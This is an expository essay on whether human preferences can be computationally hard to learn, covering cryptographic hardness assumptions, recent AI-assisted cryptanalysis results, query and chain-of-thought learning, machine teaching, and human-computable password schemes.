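The assumptions about random K-SAT and local generators are the closest to the new result. Each output bit of a local generator depends on a few bits of its seed, so finding the seed is a K-SAT puzzle with one variable per seed bit. The new algorithms solve it in subexponential time. This doesn't contradict the theorems about the diner, which assume only that no polynomial-time method exists. Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm had already found subexponential methods for long random lists in 2017.

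The new algorithms do not speed up learning parity with noise (LPN). Expressing a sum of hundreds of features in short clauses takes an extra variable for almost every addition, so n equations in n unknowns need about n² variables. A running time with an exponent of nearly n² is much worse than the time needed to try all 2ⁿ secrets. Researchers were still using LPN and random K-SAT as working assumptions in September 2026, when Li and colleagues based new hardness results on versions of them.

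The algorithms do not help with puzzles of any realistic size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before its method stops being an exhaustive search. The algorithm in the main text tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. The faster one in the appendix does so on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

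A gain is guaranteed only for even larger puzzles. Dias and Lima traced the constants in the proof for puzzles with at most a few clauses per variable and found that the guaranteed running time falls below 2ⁿ only if the variables and clauses together number more than about 2^(10⁹). Anthropic's algorithm has a lower threshold, but *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type yields a gain on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

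This changes little in practice. An observer could write the search for a person's 256-bit key as a satisfiability problem by adding a variable for every step of the cipher, for a total of many thousands. OpenAI's algorithm would then try every setting of those variables, which is far slower than trying every key.

### Structured and unstructured lattices

The barriers for weighted sums mostly rest on lattice problems, including LWE. In ordinary LWE, every equation has its own random coefficients. Engineers often save space with a structured version, in which one set of coefficients produces a batch of equations. Each new equation moves the previous coefficients one place to the right, and the one that wraps around changes sign, so 3, 1, 4, 2 becomes −2, 3, 1, 4. *Module lattices* combine several blocks of this kind. They underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards for cryptography that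 should resist quantum computers.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that an unreleased version of its Claude model had found for some module-lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), had seen the results before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives a *quasi-polynomial* running time of n^(O(log n)), where n is the size of each block and the number of blocks is fixed. Ignoring constants, this is about 2¹⁰⁰ for n = 1,024, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for an exponential algorithm.

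The constants matter, however. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The speed-up also appears only as the blocks get larger, whereas the standards keep the block size n at 256 and increase security by adding blocks. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that the most practical attacks on these systems ignore the structure.

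The episode strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on them and no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, while other results in the same release strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. In its announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Anthropic said it had become less confident in structured lattices over the long term and more confident in unstructured ones. Structured lattices had already shown a sign of weakness in July, when a Claude model found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme built on module lattices. According to Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, the attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves the scheme's security in bits.

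The learning barriers need unstructured problems because PAC learning assumes independent examples. The proofs typically turn each LWE equation into one of the person's choices, and the equation's coefficients determine the features of the options. A structured batch of equations would produce choices whose features were shifted copies of one another, so the examples would not be independent. The theorems on weighted sums therefore start from ordinary LWE or from problems about arbitrary lattices, and the new quantum algorithm solves neither.

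Huang and Juba's barrier is the most exposed to further progress, because it assumes that LWE resists even subexponential attacks. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers, use OpenAI's refutation of ETH and take slightly subexponential time. If someone extended these attacks to unstructured lattices, they might still be compatible with Huang and Juba's assumption. The assumption only needs to rule out attacks that take 2^(dᵃ) steps for some fixed a below 1, and dividing the exponent d by √log d still leaves it larger than dᵃ for large d.

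### Weaknesses that remain secret

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026) on December 5, that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods.

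Governments have revealed little more. Three US agencies said on December 2 that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), *Feds*). Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, and the center told reporters that it concerned other algorithms in current use (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

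The clearest public clue suggests a weakness in elliptic curves rather than in factoring. On December 3, Google announced that from March its Chrome browser would no longer trust certificates that depend on a signing authority using P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Martin (2026) notes in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that Google did not explain why it had singled out this curve. The security of elliptic curves depends on a different problem from factoring, and Kearns and Valiant's proofs do not use it. According to *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), Google recommends replacing P-256 with either a larger curve or RSA with 3,072-bit numbers. Google would be unlikely to recommend RSA if it knew of a fast way to factor such numbers, but this is weak evidence because the recommendation follows an existing government list and Google may not know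 what the weakness is. Mozilla's cryptographers, who also had not been told what it is, presume a substantial advance against at least one widely used public-key system, which could include RSA.

A rumor on December 4 went much further, claiming a proof that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can. That would include factoring, because Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer can factor in polynomial time. Mowshowitz reports that Mark Chen of OpenAI flatly denied the rumor.

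If the secret weakness does concern factoring, its effect on learning depends on how much faster it makes factoring. A method that was faster than the published ones but still took more than polynomial time would leave Kearns and Valiant's theorem intact, though the rules would have to be longer to be hard to learn.

A polynomial-time method would destroy their proof, but other assumptions would still support most of their conclusions:

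- Checklists joined by "or" are a type of Boolean formula, so formulas would stay hard to learn if local generators exist.
- Weighted tests that an option must all pass form a threshold circuit with two layers, so threshold circuits would stay hard if the lattice assumptions hold.
- A finite automaton with about n² states can remember log n features of an option, so automata would stay hard if Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson's encryption systems are secure.

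These replacements apply only to observers who watch without asking questions. Angluin and Kharitonov's results for observers who can also ask questions, which cover formulas, threshold circuits and combinations of automata, rely on the same number-theoretic assumptions as Kearns and Valiant's and would need new proofs.

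## What further information makes a hard rule learnable?

Most of the hardness proofs concern an observer who sees only a person's options and choices. Some of the hard rules become efficiently learnable when the observer can also interview the person, hear their reasons or look at how they decide.

| Extra information | Hard rules it makes learnable | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions the observer chooses | Finite automata, preferences that depend on about log n features, parities with some wrong answers | Pseudorandom functions, Boolean formulas |
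| A report of every step of the reasoning | Any rule that is quick to compute | Reports that are invented or leave out too much |
| Examples chosen by a teacher | Any short rule, if the teacher may hide a message in the examples | Pseudorandom functions, if the teacher may not |
| The program that makes the choices | Any rule, for prediction | Finding the option the person wants most |
| Knowledge of which rules are likely | Rules that are likely enough to try early | Random keys |

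### Questions the observer chooses

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) shows how an interviewer can learn any finite automaton from a person's answers. The interviewer may ask whether the person would accept a particular option, or may propose a complete automaton. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the person names an option on which it fails.

Suppose a tenant reads advertisements made up of good points (g) and bad points (b), and rejects a flat as soon as she meets two bad points in a row. In the version of the method in *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes, the interview goes like this:

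1. The interviewer asks about a blank advertisement, then about g and b alone. She would take all three flats, so the interviewer proposes that she accepts everything.
2. She objects that she would reject bb. The proposal treated her as being in the same state after one bad point as at the start. But another bad point makes her reject the flat in one case and not in the other, so these are different states.
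3. The interviewer now tests each state by asking what she would do if the advertisement stopped there, and what she would do if one more bad point followed. The interviewer then extends each state by one more letter and runs the same two tests.

| Advertisement so far | Would she take the flat? | And if a bad point followed? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (blank) | Yes | Yes | Start |
| g | Yes | Yes | Start |
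| b | Yes | No | One bad point |
| bg | Yes | Yes | Start |
| bb | No | No | Rejected |
| bbg | No | No | Rejected |
| bbb | No | No | Rejected |

No new states appear after the third, and the table shows which state each letter leads to, so it describes a complete automaton. After ten questions and one objection, the interviewer proposes this automaton, and it is correct.

Learning an automaton with m states over an alphabet of size a takes at most m proposals and about m²(1 + a) + m log₂ n questions, where n is the length of the longest objection. For ten states, five kinds of remark and objections of up to 30 remarks, that is about 650 questions, although there are roughly 10⁵³ such automata.

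Few people could say whether a proposed automaton matches their own rule exactly. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) shows that random examples can replace this question. The interviewer checks each proposal against random advertisements that the tenant has already judged and treats any mismatch as her objection. To keep the probability of accepting an automaton that misjudges more than 5% of advertisements to at most 1%, ten proposals need about 1,700 judged advertisements in total.

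The interviewer needs both answers to questions and objections to proposals. *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* notes that proposals and objections alone are not enough to learn automata in polynomial time. Questions alone are not enough either. If a tenant takes a flat only when 30 good and bad points come in one particular order, an interviewer might ask a billion questions before hearing a "yes".

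Questions also help when a preference depends on a few unknown features. Suppose someone's choice of red or white wine depends on 7 of a dinner's 100 features. The interviewer finds two dinners in the records that got different wines, changes one to match the other on half of the features where they differ, and asks which wine the person would choose now. The answer shows which half to search next, and after about seven questions only one feature is left, which must matter. The interviewer then looks for two dinners that match on that feature but got different wines, and repeats the search. Finding all seven features takes at most 49 questions, whereas an observer who can't ask questions might have to try 16 billion sets of features. Questions therefore make tables of about log n out of n features learnable, although these appear to be hard to learn from examples alone.

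Questions can even overcome errors in a parity. Suppose the tenant who wants an odd number of certain hidden features answers wrongly 10% of the time. The interviewer asks about a random flat, then about the same flat with the balcony added or removed. The correct answer changes only if the balcony is one of the hidden features. The tenant's two answers are both right or both wrong 82% of the time, so repeating the comparison on several flats and taking the majority result shows with high probability whether the balcony is a hidden feature. With 1,000 features, the interviewer can identify all the hidden ones with more than 99% probability using 61 flats and about 61,000 questions, as long as the errors are independent. Peng proves a similar contrast for the problem of finding the rough algebraic structure of a slightly corrupted set. If LPN is hard, no polynomial-time method can find this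 structure from random members of the set alone, but one can if the observer can also ask whether chosen items belong to the set.

Questions do not help with pseudorandom functions, whose definition already lets the tester choose the inputs.

### Reports of each step

Suppose 200 features describe a flat, and a tenant accepts it if an odd number of four of them are present: balcony, lift, garden and parking. She works this out in three steps and reports each result:

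- p: is exactly one of balcony and lift present?
- q: is exactly one of garden and parking present?
- decision: is exactly one of p and q "yes"?

A flat with a balcony, a lift and a garden gives "no" for p and "yes" for q, so she takes it. An observer who sees only her decisions and tries every set of four features has 64,684,950 sets to test. An observer who also sees p and q can look for the pair of features behind each one. This observer has 60,101 pairs to test in total, with 19,900 each for p and q and 20,301 for the decision, which may depend on p and q as well as the features.

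The advantage grows with the number of hidden features. With 20, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets, but only 19 steps, each with fewer than 24,000 possible pairs. A wrong pair matches her report half the time, so 30 flats rule out nearly all the wrong pairs. If she gives the wrong final decision 10% of the time, the right pair still matches 90% of her decisions and stands out after a few dozen more flats. The errors no longer accumulate, because the observer never has to add equations together.

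Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, split parities in this way and proved that a simple neural network trained on the intermediate steps can learn parities by gradient descent in polynomial time. In an experiment, a larger network easily learned the parity of 16 hidden bits out of 32 when trained on the intermediate steps. Without them, it had learned nothing after more than two million training iterations.

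Their main theorem covers every rule that is quick to compute. A circuit of simple gates, each depending on only a few earlier results, can carry out any such rule. If the person reports the output of every gate, the observer can learn the gates one at a time. When predicting a new choice, the observer has to rely on its own predictions of the earlier gates' outputs, but the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the gates' error rates. With 1,000 gates and an error rate of 0.001% each, that chance is at most 1%.

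The theorem covers pseudorandom preferences. Suppose someone's choices follow the Advanced Encryption Standard with a 256-bit key. The cipher first adds 128 bits of the key to the option's 128 features, modulo 2, and adds the other 128 bits one round later. If the person reports the results of both additions for a single option, the observer can find the whole key by subtraction.

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, studied reasoning that applies the same simple rule repeatedly. For example, a person might write a string of yes-or-no notes, each determined by a fixed weighted sum of the last d entries, with the last note as the decision. If an observer sees the notes, each one adds a linear inequality, and linear programming finds weights that fit them all. Assuming that threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers are hard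 to learn, no polynomial-time learner of any form can predict every such person's decisions from the decisions alone, because a long enough chain of notes can imitate any such circuit.

People's reasoning also varies from one occasion to the next. In Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, the weighted sum sets only the probability of each note, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The observer sees one random outcome per step, not the probability behind it. A polynomial-time method can still learn to predict the final decision from complete records, because fitting the weights is again a convex problem. If LPN is hard, no polynomial-time method can do this from final decisions alone.

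To prove that, Doron-Arad and colleagues turn a noisy parity into a chain of weighted sums. The first note is 1 if at least one of the hidden features is present, the second is 1 if at least two are, and so on. If three of four are present, the notes are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The last step alternately adds and subtracts them, and the result, 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, means that an odd number of features is present. An observer who sees the notes only has to learn an ordinary weighted sum at each step, instead of solving learning parity with noise (LPN).

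The reports also need to follow one line of reasoning. Suppose a couple agree on every flat but reason differently, and he explains some of the decisions while she explains the others. The observer can learn his reasoning from the flats he explains and hers from the rest. On a new flat, at least one of the two resulting predictions is likely to be right, but the observer may not be able to tell which. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* proves that predicting the couple's decisions can be infeasible even when every explanation is correct and labelled with who gave it, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard or that local pseudorandom generators exist. If the observer can choose whom to ask about which flat, learning becomes efficient again, and the number of explanations needed from each person does not grow with the accuracy required.

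### When the stated reasons are wrong

All these results assume that the reported steps are the real ones, but people are often wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair on the far right. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

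Reasons that people make up after choosing may not help an observer learn a rule that is hard to learn from choices alone. They cannot help if people make them up using only the option and the choice, and a fast program could do the same. The observer could then run that program on an ordinary record of choices and get the same help without asking anyone.

Even incomplete reasons can help. If the tenant with 20 hidden features reveals 16 of them, the observer has to find only four more among the remaining 184, which leaves 46 million possible sets, few enough to try. Nobody knows how few steps are enough in general. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of reported steps could give the same advantage for parities as a number that grows with the input.

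An observer can also test the stated reasons by learning the steps from some of the reports and using them to predict choices the person has not yet explained. In the stockings experiment, a model built on the shoppers' stated reasons would have failed to predict their preference for the right-hand pair, because the pairs were identical. If a model built on reported steps predicts well and no model built on choices alone does, the reports must contain information about the rule.

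### A helpful teacher

A person who wants to be understood can choose which examples to show. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026) gives the standard definition of a *teaching set*, a set of labeled examples that only one rule in the class fits. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the size of the smallest teaching set for the rule that needs the most examples.

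A tenant whose checklist requires a lift and rules out the ground floor can teach it to an observer with four flats. She accepts two flats that meet both conditions, one with every other feature and one with none, which shows that nothing else is on the list. She then rejects an upper-floor flat that lacks only the lift and a flat with a lift that fails only because it is on the ground floor. A checklist with k conditions takes k + 2 such examples, while an observer of random flats needed about 3,650 for a guarantee of at most 5% error.

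Teaching works similarly for rewards. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the reward is a weighted sum of features, and each demonstrated action adds linear inequalities that the weights must satisfy. Many of these inequalities follow from others, so the teacher looks for a small set of demonstrations whose inequalities imply all the rest. For example, someone who values a square meter at 30 euros can show that they would pay 29 euros for an extra one but not 31. An observer who saw their responses to random offers between 0 and 100 euros would need about a hundred offers to estimate the value as closely.

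These savings are in data; finding a checklist or a set of weights was already quick. For a pseudorandom preference with a 256-bit key, about 300 ordinary choices normally rule out every other key, so they already form a teaching set, but the observer still can't find the key.

But with 128 features per option, a teacher could cheat by picking two options whose features spell out the key in binary. An observer who knows about the arrangement can then read the key directly. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) describes such prearranged codes as *coding tricks*. They make any short rule easy to teach, so teaching a rule this way doesn't show how hard it is to infer from behavior.

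Learning theorists have tried to exclude such tricks. *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (2022) explains a widely used condition by Goldman and Mathias, under which a learner that settles on a rule after seeing the teacher's examples must settle on the same rule after seeing additional examples that fit it. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) gives the scheme that needs the fewest examples under this condition. This scheme requires that no two rules both fit all the examples in their combined teaching sets.

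The condition still allows a teacher to pass on a key. Suppose the teacher shows the two coded options along with 300 ordinary choices. The observer tries every ordered pair of options as the key and keeps the one that reproduces all the choices. There are fewer than 100,000 pairs, so this takes only a moment. Further examples change nothing, because only the true key fits the first 300. The condition limits how few examples a teacher can use, but it was not designed to stop a teacher from saving the learner a long search.

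A stricter condition would require that no efficient test can tell the teacher's examples from ordinary ones. A teacher would then not help with learning a pseudorandom preference, because a learner that succeeded only when given the teacher's examples would itself be such a test.

### Access to the mechanism

An observer who has a copy of the program that makes someone's choices can run it on new options to predict what that person will choose. This works even if the code is unreadable, because the observer doesn't need to understand it.

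Having the code is not always enough to find out what the person wants. Cryptographers call rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but reveals as little as possible about how *program obfuscation*. The public-key encryption that Kearns and Valiant used is a familiar example of code with a hidden secret, because the public encryption program reveals nothing useful about how to decrypt.

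Suppose a collector wants only the bottle whose serial number encrypts to a target number. The collector's program encrypts the serial number of each bottle offered and compares the result with the target. An observer who has the program can predict whether the collector will want any given bottle, but to find the right bottle, the observer would have to decrypt the target. With the RSA public key N = 33, e = 3 and a target of 26, the observer could try every number and find bottle 5, but this search is infeasible with a key of realistic size.

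Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscation method can hide everything about every program. For some programs, any version of the code reveals something that an observer could not efficiently learn from the program's outputs.

A record of someone's brain detailed enough to simulate their decisions would bypass the barrier to prediction, just as a program would. A less detailed record might still supply some intermediate steps, as reports do, if the observer could work out which signal corresponds to which step.

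### Knowing which rules are likely

An observer usually knows something about which rules are likely, for example that tenants are more likely to care about rent than about whether the street number is prime. The observer can express this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability assigned to each possible rule before seeing any choices, and then try the most likely rules first. At most 1/p rules can have probability p or more, so the search reaches a rule with probability p within 1/p tries.

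Suppose a person's rule is 256 bits long, but the observer's prior gives it a probability of one in a million. The observer finds it after at most a million tries instead of up to 2²⁵⁶. It also takes less data to be confident in the rule, because ln(1/p) replaces ln |H| in the earlier formula. For an error of 5% and a failure probability of 1%, the observer needs about 370 comparisons instead of about 3,640.

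A general preference for simple rules helps much less, because a prior that favors short programs gives every 256-bit program the same probability. Joshi and colleagues see no hope of efficiently learning every program of a given length. To shorten the search, a prior has to favor a small number of rules, or a class of rules that can be learned quickly, such as weighted sums.

No prior helps with a random key, because the proof that pseudorandom preferences are unlearnable already assumes that the observer knows the exact distribution the key was drawn from.

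The key's unpredictability matters more than its length. If a person's rule used a 256-bit key computed in a known way from their date of birth, an observer would have only about 40,000 dates to try.

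## Could a person hold a preference that no efficient learner can predict?

A motivated person probably could hold such a preference, at least over as many choices as an observer is likely to see. Nobody can run a modern cipher in their head, but cryptographers have designed much simpler rules that people can follow unaided and that seem infeasible to predict. People are much less likely to acquire such a rule as an ordinary taste.

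### A secret rule for mental arithmetic

Blocki, Blum and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Human Computable Passwords*, wanted people to be able to work out passwords in their heads that would stay safe even if a thief had seen many of their other passwords. The user first memorizes a random digit for each of n pictures, say 100. A computer then shows 14 of the pictures in places numbered 0 to 13, and the user

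1. adds the digits of the pictures in places 10 and 11, and keeps the last digit of the sum;
2. finds the picture in the place with that number;
3. adds its digit to the digits of the pictures in places 12 and 13, and answers with the last digit of the total.

In the example, place 10 shows lightning (9) and place 11 shows a dog (3). Their sum is 12, which ends in 2, so the user looks at place 2, which shows cartoon characters (7). Adding this 7 to the values for a man standing on a globe (4) and a kangaroo (5) gives 16, so the answer is 6.

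This takes nine mental operations: five digits to recall, three additions and one lookup. The paper's lead author spent about two hours memorizing digits for 100 pictures and, with practice, needed 7.5 seconds per answer.

We can turn the scheme into a preference. Suppose a diner secretly assigns a digit to each of 100 dishes, applies the three steps to any 14-course menu, and orders the menu if the answer is 5 or more. If a program could learn to predict these orders with 60% accuracy, a thief could train it on known answers, relabeled as "order" or "refuse". The thief could guess a new answer by picking at random from the five digits that fit the program's prediction, and would be right 12% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The diner's orders are therefore at least as hard to predict as the passwords.

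### How many answers an observer needs

The secret has 100 digits and each answer reveals at most one digit, so even an observer with unlimited computing power needs about 100 answers. Blocki and colleagues proved that statistical methods, which work from averages, need about n^1.5 answers for n pictures, or 1,000 answers for 100 pictures, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

This is because knowing the digits of any two pictures in a challenge leaves at least one of the three digits in the final sum unknown, so every answer remains equally likely. A faint pattern appears only with three pictures. The digits in places 0, 12 and 13 add up to the answer 19% of the time, because place 0 is the right one to look up in a tenth of challenges and the sum matches by chance in a tenth of the rest.

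Improper learning doesn't help here. If two challenges differ only in the last picture, their answers differ by the difference between those two pictures' digits. A program that predicts answers slightly better than chance can therefore be used to guess the secret digits slightly better than chance.

No hardness proof covers every kind of algorithm, but Blocki and colleagues conjecture that no polynomial-time method can succeed with fewer than about n^1.5 answers. They also show that one succeeds with slightly more. The rule is therefore efficiently learnable in theory from random menus, and in practice the diner is protected only if the observer sees too few orders to learn it.

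### Attacks that use more than averages

As with parities, the statistical bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination. An observer could guess the digits of ten of the 100 pictures, with 10¹⁰ possible guesses. In about one challenge in 110, the pictures in places 10 and 11 are both among those ten. The observer then knows which picture the user looked up, and the answer gives an exact linear equation. About 10,000 answers supply enough equations to solve for the other 90 digits. Blocki and colleagues estimate that such an attack takes about 10^√n × n³ steps for n pictures, which is 10¹⁶ for 100 pictures and feasible. With only 1,000 answers, the observer would have to guess about 27 digits, and 10²⁷ guesses are too many.

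The diner's orders resist this attack better than the passwords do, because "5 or more" does not give the attacker an equation. A longer rule would also make the attack harder. If five pictures determined the lookup and the user added 11 at the end, each answer would take 33 operations, or about 27 seconds at the lead author's speed. The same ten guesses would then need about 27 million answers, which would take the user more than 20 years without a break.

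Blocki and colleagues also gave the problem to a general-purpose constraint solver on a desktop computer, with a limit of two and a half days.

| Pictures | Answers seen | Time to find the secret |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 50 | 23.5 hours |
| 26 | 100 | 40 minutes |
| 30 | 100 | Not found |
| 30 | 300 | 2.3 hours |
| 50 | 1,000 | Not found |
| 50 | 10,000 | 7 hours |
| 100 | 10,000 | Not found |

The failures are weak evidence of security, since they come from one solver on one old machine. The successes show that a secret of 26 digits is too short to be secure, even though it has 10²⁶ possible values.

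An observer may also notice how long someone hesitates. People add two digits more slowly when the sum exceeds ten. *Exploiting Behavioral Side-Channels in Observation Resilient Cognitive Authentication Schemes* (2020) uses this delay to attack other mental schemes that keep only the last digit of a sum.

### What else people can compute in their heads

Blum and Vempala (2017) proposed a general model of mental calculation in *The Complexity of Human Computation*. In this model, a person has a large long-term memory that is slow to write to but quick to read, and a working memory that holds only two or three items. A rule counts as usable if the person can learn the procedure in ten minutes, memorize the secret in two hours, including all later rehearsals, and work out each answer within a minute.

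The model counts exact steps because the usual distinction between polynomial and exponential time means little for such small inputs. For a word of x letters, the exponential 10^(x/10) is smaller than the linear 10(x + 10) up to x = 25. The attacker may use 10²⁴ steps. This limit is no longer very high, since the fastest supercomputers perform more than 10¹⁸ operations a second and would reach it in under 12 days.

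One of Blum and Vempala's rules, Skip-To-My-Lou, uses a secret digit for each letter. The user starts with the digit of a word's last letter and adds the digits of all the letters in order, keeping only the last digit of each total. Whenever the total is below 5, the user writes it down. If A is 1, B is 2 and so on, GMAIL gives the totals 9, 2, 3, 2 and 4, and the user writes 2324. They offer a version of this rule as a candidate one-way function. They also use the rule to build a pseudorandom generator, and they hope its output looks random but have no proof (Blum and Vempala, 2020, *The complexity of human computation via a concrete model*).

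Computers can easily infer many of the rules that people apply in their heads. In *Cryptanalysis of a Cognitive Authentication Scheme*, Golle and Wagner recovered users' secrets from two schemes published in 2006, taking a few seconds after observing a small number of logins. In *Human-Usable Password Schemas*, Rosenfeld (2016) broke another scheme in under a second with about seven examples. Each digit of a password in that scheme gives the attacker one definite equation. Rosenfeld conjectures that a desktop computer can break any rule of this type within a day if a person can apply it in 30 seconds.

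Skip-To-My-Lou is harder to break because the attacker can't tell which letters produced the written digits, and so must consider many possible sets of equations. Rosenfeld's program broke it within minutes for ten-letter words but often failed on 15-letter words even after several days. The picture scheme also hides which equation applies, since the attacker doesn't see which picture the user looked up.

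Human limits therefore don't rule out a computational barrier. Even an ordinary preference can create one when a person uses a computer. Someone may want to save the encrypted drive that holds their family photographs and not care about the one that holds old invoices. An observer who sees only the encrypted data can't predict which drive they will save. The difficulty disappears once the observer sees what is on the drives, so it comes from how the options appear to the observer, not from the person's taste.

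### The effort of following a hard rule

Few people would bother to do secret arithmetic to choose their dinner. *Usability of Humanly Computable Passwords* (Samadi, Vempala and Kalai, 2017) reports a study in which 66 paid crowd workers learned one of two much simpler rules, which replace each letter of a website's name with another. Learning took 11 minutes for one rule and 21 for the other, and working out an eight-character password took 19 to 25 seconds. About 60% of the participants dropped out within a month. Of those who stayed, only 25% in one group and 42% in the other got through the last session without pressing a button that displayed their secret. These rules offer little protection, because a thief who has seen about seven passwords knows most of the letter substitutions. Fewer people would probably stick with harder rules, since *Trenchcoat* (2023) reports that people tend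 to abandon such methods as they become more difficult.

People also forget the secret if they rarely use it. Blocki and colleagues estimate that someone who rarely logged in would need about 71 extra rehearsals in the first year to remember 100 digits. A diner who eats out once a month would also need extra rehearsals, and would have less reason to do them than someone protecting a bank account.

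This argument applies only to rules that people follow deliberately. People can like a face or a melody without rehearsal, but the brain does far more computation to produce that reaction than anyone can do by conscious arithmetic. A brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and, as we saw, even networks with two hidden layers can be hard to learn. We therefore can't infer much about how complicated an effortless taste can be from how hard it is to add digits in one's head.

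But a large network doesn't necessarily compute a hard function, and noise makes some hard functions difficult for a brain to compute. Suppose a taste depends on whether an odd number of 100 intermediate results are "yes", and the brain gets each result wrong 1% of the time. The answer is then right only 57% of the time, and a person who faced the same choice twice would choose the same way only 51% of the time. In the 1950s John von Neumann showed that a machine can compute reliably with unreliable parts by duplicating its work. A brain could do the same, but there is no obvious reason it would do so to make someone's taste in flats unpredictable.

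### Small changes that reverse a choice

If a restaurant replaces the last dish on a menu with a random one, the secretive diner's decision reverses about half the time. The same dish can improve one menu and spoil another. Most tastes don't seem to work this way. For example, someone who likes a flat will usually still like it if the doorbell is changed.

Learning theory makes this observation precise. Suppose n yes-or-no features are independent coin tosses, and on average I of the n possible single-feature changes would reverse a choice. An observer can then predict the choices with an error of about ε by fitting a polynomial of degree I/ε, which takes about n^(I/ε) steps. For fixed I and ε, this is polynomial in n. For a pseudorandom function it is not, because I is about n/2. Even when I is small, the guarantee is weak in practice, since with 100 features, I = 1 and an error of 10%,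 the bound is 10²⁰ steps.

A tiny change can reverse a person's choice in a way that is easy to predict. For someone with a peanut allergy, even a trace of peanut always counts against a dish, and an observer can learn that from a few examples. In the hard cases, the effect of a change depends on many other features.

Stable choices can still follow a rule that is hard to learn, though. A person might form 100 broad impressions of a flat, each based on many details, and combine them by a rule as complicated as the diner's. A new doorbell wouldn't change any of the impressions, but changing one impression could easily reverse the decision. A rule can also be hard to learn even when each change always counts the same way, as with the earlier diner who wants one perfect course and faces contrived menus. The argument from small changes is therefore strongest when the options vary naturally and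 the observer describes them in roughly the terms the person uses.

### Tastes that people learn from each other

People pick up many of their tastes in food, clothes and music from those around them. A child's brain has limited computing power, so if a child can acquire a taste just by watching what others choose, some efficient learner can predict that taste.

That leaves open whether anyone else knows the method. A child may start with inborn assumptions that greatly narrow the search. Secret keys differ from person to person, but if all humans share these assumptions, researchers have to discover them only once.

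Children also get more than a record of choices. Adults explain, correct them and answer their questions, which can make a hard rule learnable. The picture scheme could spread this way. Anyone can teach the procedure in a few minutes, and a parent could tell a child the secret digits, which the child might never work out by watching.

The argument is weakest for personal tastes, which nobody else has to learn. Someone may avoid oysters after getting sick from them, or love a song because it was playing on a happy evening. The brain formed these tastes efficiently, but from experiences that an observer never sees. Learning a rule from private experience can be easy even when inferring it from the resulting choices is hard, just as the diner can memorize 100 digits that nobody else can find.

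Private experiences alone do not make choices hard to predict. If each one only adds to or subtracts from the appeal of a particular food or song, the person's preferences are a weighted sum with unusual weights, which an observer can learn from a moderate number of choices. To be as unpredictable as the diner, a person would have to combine their memories more intricately, such as by letting two memories determine which third memory counts.

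## Do data on human choices look like the hard cases?

Data on human choices mostly do not look like the hard cases. In the largest datasets, fairly simple rules predict much of what people choose, and flexible programs predict more as they get more data. But many of these studies predict a group's average choices, and individuals in the group could still follow rules that are hard to learn.

### What a hard rule would leave in the data

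Suppose the diner with a secret digit for each of 100 dishes has practiced enough to make almost no mistakes. The diner gives the same answer when shown the same menu a month later. Yet a program trained on a few hundred of the diner's other orders does no better than guessing. No single dish makes an order more likely, and doubling the recorded orders from 100 to 200 doesn't help the program.

A person's rule could also be only partly hard to learn. For instance, they might rule out expensive menus and then use secret arithmetic to choose among the rest. A model would quickly learn that they avoid expensive menus, and the same signs would appear in the choices it still got wrong.

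If we see each choice only once, we can't distinguish a pseudorandom rule from pure whim. The most informative sign of a rule is that the person makes the same choices when asked again, since choices made on a whim often change.

### The noise ceiling

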